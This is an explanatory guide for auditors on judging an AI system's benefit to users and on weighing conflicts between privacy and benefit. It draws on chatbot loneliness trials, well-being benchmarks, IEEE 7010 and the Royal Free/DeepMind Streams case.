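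The people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. That is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for longer would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two-week group also saw more people, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

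An auditor should be careful with this result too:

- The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, and the one-day group $5.71. The extra money may have cheered people up or paid for a night out.
- About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.
- Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out the people who value it most.
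- The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large, and a significant result from a trial that is small for its effect tends to be an overestimate.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This growth is also puzzling, because ChatGPT's usage records showed no significant difference between the groups by then.

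Even if the effect is real, ChatGPT may not leave its users worse off overall. An auditor would have to weigh the slight increase in loneliness against whatever users achieved with ChatGPT's help. In their trial, Zhao and colleagues recorded how long people worked, which hardly changed, but not how much they got done.

Trials of companion chatbots have mostly found little effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot for three weeks were no less lonely than people who played word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested AI that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. The AI lifted people's mood for a while, but after a month had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. A mood survey at the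 end of a conversation would have made this AI look beneficial.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links heavier use of companion chatbots to lower well-being later, partly through less time with other people. This is weaker evidence than a trial would give, because people chose for themselves how much to use the chatbots.

Products with a narrow purpose have done somewhat better. The breakup chatbot still had a small advantage after a month. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had a purpose-built well-being app, but those with the app improved faster.

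### Benchmarks that score answers for well-being

Trials take weeks and cost a lot, and developers may replace the model before the results arrive. Well-being benchmarks are much faster because they score a model's answers without involving any users.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo released in 2025, has 1,229 questions on seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer. Other language models grade the responses to the rest, including on areas the question wasn't about. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises a weak area more than an ordinary average does. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100.

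HumaneBench, also from 2025, comes from a group called Building Humane Technology. It has 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. AI judges score each answer against principles that include respecting the user's attention and protecting their long-term well-being. Each model takes the test three times, with its normal settings, with an instruction to put well-being first, and with an instruction to disregard it. Many models did much worse when told to disregard well-being, so a model's good score is weak evidence about a product whose maker has given the model different instructions.

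Both benchmarks depend on their designers' idea of a good life. A user with no religion might not want a chatbot that scores well on faith. Even if everyone agreed on the scoring, a good answer would help only if the user read it, believed it and acted on it, and the action turned out well.

Fang and colleagues also used AI to classify the chatbot's messages in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which allows a rough check of whether better answers go with better outcomes. The text version's messages looked best. 47% of them were empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral voice, and they most often reminded people of the value of human company. Yet for the same amount of use, text users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than users of either voice.

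The differences in outcome were small and faded among heavy users, and hearing a voice may itself be comforting. The trial shows that ranking products by their answers can give a different order from ranking them by their users' outcomes, but one trial can't show that kind answers are bad for people.

A benchmark is still useful for catching bad answers. An auditor who finds that a chatbot encourages a teenager to skip meals can object without waiting for a trial. But a high benchmark score shows only that the product is worth testing on people.

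### IEEE 7010 and measuring well-being over time

IEEE, whose certification programme has no criteria for beneficence, published a separate method for assessing well-being in 2020. IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, so it offers guidance and sets no pass mark. It has five activities:

1. The developer works out whom the system might affect, including people who never use it, and consults them.
2. It chooses indicators of well-being from 12 domains, such as health, work, community and satisfaction with life.
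3. It plans how to collect the data, and collects it.
4. It analyses the data and uses the results to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process over the system's life.

At the hospital, this would involve patients as well as doctors, and the supplier would have to keep monitoring the system after selling it. Both improve on ALTAI's questions about harm.

It is difficult to link the indicators to the system. Patients' satisfaction with life depends far more on their illness, family and income than on software that summarises notes. If it rises after the hospital installs the software, the auditor can't tell why. Broad indicators are useful for revealing unexpected effects, such as lonelier staff, but the auditor also needs a comparison group and an outcome that the software directly affects. IEEE 7010 is therefore most useful for deciding what to measure.

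### Benefit questions in public-sector assessments

Some governments ask about benefits before they use an automated system. Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to assign a system one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards. Departments must also answer questions about what public benefits they expect, how the system will meet clients' needs, and whether they considered non-automated alternatives. They have to publish the results.

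These are good questions, and publishing the answers lets outsiders challenge them. But the answers are forecasts, like the potential benefits that organisations document under the NIST framework, and the department that writes the answers usually wants the project to go ahead. An auditor should therefore treat them as claims to test later.

Amsterdam didn't correct its published forecast of Smart Check's benefits after piloting the algorithm. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, says that Smart Check can identify applications that need investigation better than staff can, and that it reduces unnecessary investigations. The pilot contradicted both claims. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after stopping the pilot, and left both claims in. The entry gives Smart Check's status as "out of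 use" but doesn't explain why. It also says that the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, but doesn't record the answer.

A simple remedy would be to give every expected benefit a number, a date and a space for the result. An auditor could then check whether the department had filled in the space and whether the evidence supported the result.

### A trial the hospital could run

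The hospital can get better evidence than a forecast without organising a national trial. It probably can't install the software on every ward at once, so it could draw lots to decide which wards get it first. The wards still waiting would serve as the baseline. Pharmacists who don't know which wards have the software could check the medication lists of patients going home.

The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. Suppose 5% of medication lists contain a serious error, and the supplier has promised to reduce that to 4%. The hospital would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because patients on the same ward share doctors, so their results are not independent.

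A small hospital could join with others that use the same software. Or it could measure a more common outcome, such as any difference between the medication list and the patient's notes. The hospital would then get an answer sooner, but many of those differences do no harm, so the auditor could certify only that the lists were more accurate, not that patients were safer.

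## What should an auditor do when the principles conflict?

A hospital may be able to treat patients better by sharing their records with a technology company, but doing so can betray the patients' trust. An auditor who assesses privacy and beneficence separately may then find that the hospital fails on privacy and succeeds on beneficence, with no obvious way to reach an overall verdict.

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, faced this conflict when it worked with Google's AI company DeepMind on an app called Streams. Between 2016 and 2024, several bodies examined the project's effects on privacy, trust and patients' health.

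### The Streams app

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects up to 15% of adults admitted to British hospitals. It has few early symptoms, so doctors detect it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Streams checked each new creatinine result and alerted specialists by phone if it suggested an injury.

Streams ran a fixed clinical rule that NHS England had standardised and that Royal Free London calls "a simple decision tree". Because the rule was not learned from data, the app could not memorise training records. It did need access to patients' records, and the dispute was about how many records the trust supplied.

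According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024), the trust signed an agreement with Google on 29 September 2015 and transferred the identifiable records of about 1.6 million people that October. A live feed of new data continued until September 2017. Most of these people had attended the trust's hospitals in the previous five years or had blood tests processed by its laboratories. They did not know about the transfer, and nobody asked for their consent. The trust also did not use the English legal procedure for sharing confidential medical information without consent. The agreement entitled Google and DeepMind to use the records for purposes beyond patient care.

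DeepMind designed the app with invented data, then used real records to test its safety. Google's witness said the tests involved 200 to 300 patients, while the claimant's lawyers said they involved all 1.6 million. The High Court judge accepted the lower figure, and the Court of Appeal did not need to settle the point. If the lower figure is right, the tests used less than 0.02% of the records transferred.

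There is a reasonable explanation for transferring more records than the tests used. The rule compares a patient's latest creatinine result with earlier ones, and nobody knows in advance who will arrive at the hospital. But the rule looks back only a year, so it did not need five years of records.

### What the reviews examined

#### The regulator and the law firm

In July 2017, the ICO ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. As the ICO explained in *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately informed patients that it would use their data in the test. DeepMind (2017) acknowledged the ICO was not satisfied that this use had a legal basis. The trust could keep using Streams, but it had to establish a proper legal basis, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an independent audit.

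The trust hired the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in 2018 that the use of Streams was lawful, though the trust could improve some areas (Linklaters' *Digital health*). *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) says the audit covered the trust's current arrangements with DeepMind. The campaign group medConfidential pointed out that Linklaters had excluded any "historical review of issues arising prior to the date of our appointment". It also said the auditors did not explain why the trust had needed 1.6 million records.

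Linklaters concluded that a hospital may test software on confidential records if the test needs them, uses as few as possible and has the right controls, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*. The unanswered question about the 1.6 million records is more important because that conclusion depends on it.

The National Data Guardian (2018), who advises the health service on confidentiality, objected to Linklaters' test for a breach of confidence. Linklaters asked whether sharing the data would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. The National Data Guardian wanted to ask what patients would reasonably expect, on the principle of "no surprises". She also rejected the argument that testing the app counted as direct care, since doctors could not rely on it while it was still being tested, and she questioned using so much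 data for a system that would benefit relatively few of the people concerned.

The ICO closed the case a year later. In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO accepted that the trust had considered necessity and proportionality, and that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. It agreed with the National Data Guardian about patients' expectations, but the law of confidence was outside its remit.

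#### The review panel

DeepMind's health division set up a panel of independent reviewers and paid for their work. The reviewers did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements and could commission their own experts. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published 12 principles for judging the company, including privacy, transparency, benefit to the people who supply the data, and not exaggerating what a product can do.

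This review came closest of all to examining trust. The panel warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda if DeepMind did not explain how it planned to make money. That finding is about trustworthiness and does not show how many of the 1.6 million people trusted DeepMind, most of whom never had a chance to decide.

#### The evaluations of patients' health

University College London led two evaluations of the new way of working, which combined Streams with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol. Several DeepMind employees co-authored them. The researchers compared the Royal Free Hospital before and after the change, using Barnet Hospital as a baseline because it belongs to the same trust but did not have Streams.

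*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) studied patients who arrived at hospital as emergencies with acute kidney injury. The main outcome was whether their kidney function had recovered by the time they left. The study found no immediate change in recovery, with an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.87, so the study could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. Recovery rates then began to improve at the Royal Free, but the difference in trend from Barnet was not statistically significant.

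Care did become faster. The share of cases that doctors failed to recognise fell from 12.4% to 3.3%, and specialists typically looked at an alert within 12 minutes. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison with Barnet, because the researchers measured recognition only at the Royal Free.

*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019), the second evaluation, covered patients who developed the condition in hospital. It again found no effect on recovery (odds ratio 1.00). The average cost of care fell by £2,123 per patient relative to Barnet, although the confidence interval ran from £222 to £4,024 and the figure excluded the cost of the technology.

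Royal Free London began its announcement of these results by saying that the app had cut detection time "from hours to minutes". A reader could easily assume that more patients had recovered.

#### The court claim

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

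A claim of this kind requires everyone represented to have the same interest, so even the person with the weakest case must have a realistic chance of winning. That person might have visited the hospital once with a bruised leg and posted about it publicly on social media. The judges considered such a person's case too weak, so the whole claim failed.

The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. They also criticised Google for citing press interviews that two patients had given for public-spirited reasons, when the company had taken large amounts of medical data for its own commercial purposes without patients' knowledge or consent. The ruling should therefore not count as evidence that the project respected privacy.

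#### The question nobody answered

| Review | Principle examined | Result | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, 2017 | Privacy | The trust broke the law | Whether Streams helped patients |
| Linklaters, 2018 | Privacy | Current use was lawful | Why the trust had needed 1.6 million records |
| Review panel, 2018 | Trust | DeepMind should be more open | Whether patients trusted it |
| Connell and colleagues, 2019 | Beneficence | Faster detection, no proven gain in recovery | Whether the app needed so much data |
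| Court of Appeal, 2024 | Privacy | The group could not sue together | Whether any individual could win |

None of these reviews established whether the benefit justified the loss of privacy. The ICO ruled before the evaluators had published their results, and the evaluators did not examine privacy. Nobody tested whether the trust could have detected as many kidney injuries with fewer records. Without that comparison, it is unclear how far privacy and patients' health conflicted.

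### Bias audits and sensitive data

Privacy can also conflict with fairness. To check whether the hospital's note-summarising software makes more errors for some ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know patients' ethnicity, which is special category data.

The EU AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk AI systems, who could process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, extended the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, so a hospital can now rely on it, not just the hospital's AI supplier.

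One safeguard bars the provider from letting other parties access the sensitive data, which could obstruct independent audits. On a strict reading, an outside auditor would have to design the test, have the provider run it and see only the totals.

Guessing people's ethnicity from their names, as some recruitment companies did, does not solve the problem. The ICO considers such guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias, so using them for this purpose breaks data protection law.

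An example shows how wrong guesses can hide discrimination. Many recruitment companies use the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of white and black candidates, and the company guesses ethnicity correctly for 80% of each group:

| | Using true ethnicity | Using guesses |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates selected | 50% | 47% |
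| Black candidates selected | 35% | 38% |
| Lower rate as a share of the higher | 70% | 81% |
| Four-fifths rule | Fail | Pass |

The wrong guesses put some candidates in the wrong group, so the two groups' selection rates look more alike than they are. The company has created sensitive data about every candidate and still missed the bias.

Asking candidates for their demographic details is better for both privacy and accuracy, but some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. One company in the ICO's audits put the people who had declined into a separate dataset and used it to validate the tool again. Other companies removed demographic details from the tool's inputs. This uses less sensitive data, but an auditor then cannot check whether the tool discriminates through other information, such as a candidate's postcode.

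### The accuracy cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a result. It usually makes models less accurate because developers add noise during training, and small groups often lose the most accuracy. A model learns about a group from what its members' records have in common, and this signal is weaker for a smaller group, while the noise stays the same.

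The same problem affects published statistics. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients in each ethnic group whose summaries contained an error, and adds the standard type of privacy noise to each count, with ε set to 1. The noise typically moves a count by one or two. That changes the error rate by about 0.01 percentage points in a group of 10,000 patients, but by about 3.5 points in a group of 40, which could hide a real difference between groups or create a false one.

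*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that a gender classifier trained with differential privacy was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) reported more encouraging results from models trained on 193,311 chest X-rays. With differential privacy at an ε of roughly 8, the probability that the model ranked a patient with a given condition above one without it fell from about 90% to about 87%. Differential privacy largely did not increase discrimination by age or sex, but difficult diagnoses and some subgroups appeared to lose more accuracy.

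An ε of 8 is also a very weak guarantee, so the hospital would lose accuracy and gain little privacy. An auditor should ask for the value of ε and for each group's accuracy with and without differential privacy. The hospital might protect patients better by keeping an ordinary model on its own computers and strictly limiting who can use it.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

#### Fixed minimums

An auditor can set a minimum for each principle and fail any system that falls below one. This prevents a developer from using a large benefit to excuse a serious breach of privacy. But it doesn't help anyone choose between two systems that both pass.

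For Streams, the minimums might be that patients know how the trust uses their records and that the app improves their care. The tests in 2015 and 2016 would not have met the first. By 2019, the trust had improved its privacy information, so the result would depend on the second. Streams would pass if the auditor counted faster detection as better care, but not if the auditor counted only better recovery.

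#### Weighted scores

Weighted scores let a strength offset a weakness. Suppose an auditor gives Streams 2 out of 10 for privacy, 6 for trustworthiness and 6 for benefit, and the pass mark is 5. With equal weights, the average is 4.7 and Streams fails. If benefit counts twice, the average is 5.0 and it passes. The choice of weights therefore decides the verdict, without any new evidence about the app. A faster diagnosis for one patient also probably does not make up for another patient's loss of confidentiality.

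#### A documented justification

The ICO used a third method when it audited recruitment tools. Under its criterion on "privacy trade-offs", it expected companies to identify each conflict between privacy and another interest, consider the options, assess the effect on people's rights, and record what they chose and why. It also recommended that a senior person approve the decision and that the company review it regularly.

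The companies mostly identified the same three conflicts. More data can make a tool more accurate, but the law requires companies to collect only the data they need. More complex models can be more accurate but harder to explain. A full technical explanation can be harder for candidates to understand than a simple one.

Several companies had not recorded any assessment of trade-offs, and some could not show that they had considered them at all. One had recorded its design decisions but not the risks and benefits of the alternatives, and in some cases it later did something different.

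This method suits conflicts with no single right answer, and it gives critics something specific to dispute. But the method mostly tests whether someone thought about the problem. The trust would have failed in 2016, since the ICO later had to tell it to complete a privacy impact assessment. In 2019 it passed, because it could show that it had considered necessity and proportionality. An auditor should also check when the organisation wrote its justification, because a reason written after a regulator complained may not be the reason for the decision.

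#### A decision by the people affected

The trust could have asked patients before it transferred their records. The National Data Guardian reports that the public generally wants the health service to use data to improve care, but also wants to know how it does so and wants clear, consistent rules. Patients might well have approved Streams, provided that Google could not use their records for anything else.

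Deciding who should speak for 1.6 million people is harder. All of them gave up some privacy, but only some would ever have a kidney injury. A panel of kidney patients might approve a data transfer that a panel drawn from everyone would reject. A majority also can't consent for the minority, so patients would still need a way to opt out. Those who opted out might miss a warning that could have helped them, and the hospital trust would have to explain that clearly.

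#### Do the verdicts differ?

| Method | The tests in 2015–16 | The app in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimums | Fail | Depends on what counts as a benefit |
| Weighted scores | Fail, unless hoped-for benefits count heavily | Depends on the weights |
| Documented justification | Fail | Pass |
| Decision by those affected | Fail, because nobody asked them | No verdict, because nobody had asked them |

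The methods lead to largely the same conclusion about the tests, which used patients' records without their knowledge and before anyone had shown a benefit. They lead to different conclusions about the later app, by which time the trust had corrected many of the faults and the benefits were real but modest. An auditor can therefore identify a clear failure without a complete theory of how to balance the principles.

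In closer cases, the methods work best together. Fixed minimums can rule out unlawful or indefensible options. The organisation can then consult the people affected and justify its choice among the remaining options in writing. A weighted score adds little, although trying several sets of weights can show how much the verdict depends on them.

### Should the auditor make the choice?

When principles conflict, auditors can describe the trade-off and leave the choice to people who have to answer for it, just as they can report a benefit and let others decide whether it is worth the money. The public can hold a hospital board or a minister responsible far more easily than an audit firm.

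At the Royal Free, an auditor could have set out several options, such as transferring five years of records, transferring one year of blood tests, or sending a patient's results only on admission. For each one, the auditor could have estimated how many kidney injuries doctors would miss and how many people's records would leave the hospital. The board could then have chosen an option and published its reasons. But an auditor who finds that an option is illegal has to report it as a failure, not present it as one of the choices.

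The objection is that auditors influence the decision before they measure anything, by choosing what to examine. Linklaters and the trust excluded events before the firm's appointment, which removed the most controversial part of the project from the audit. The evaluators left out the cost of the technology, which made the savings look larger than they may have been. Neither report contained a false statement, but a board that received only these two reports would see a lawful app that saved money.

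No auditor can examine everything, so publishing the scope is the best available safeguard. The report should state who set the scope, what it leaves out and why. The people affected should be able to comment on the scope before the work begins. If the client insists on excluding the central question, the auditor can decline the job or state the exclusion next to the verdict. At the Royal Free, medConfidential could challenge the audit's omission of the history because Linklaters had listed the exclusion and the trust had published the full report.
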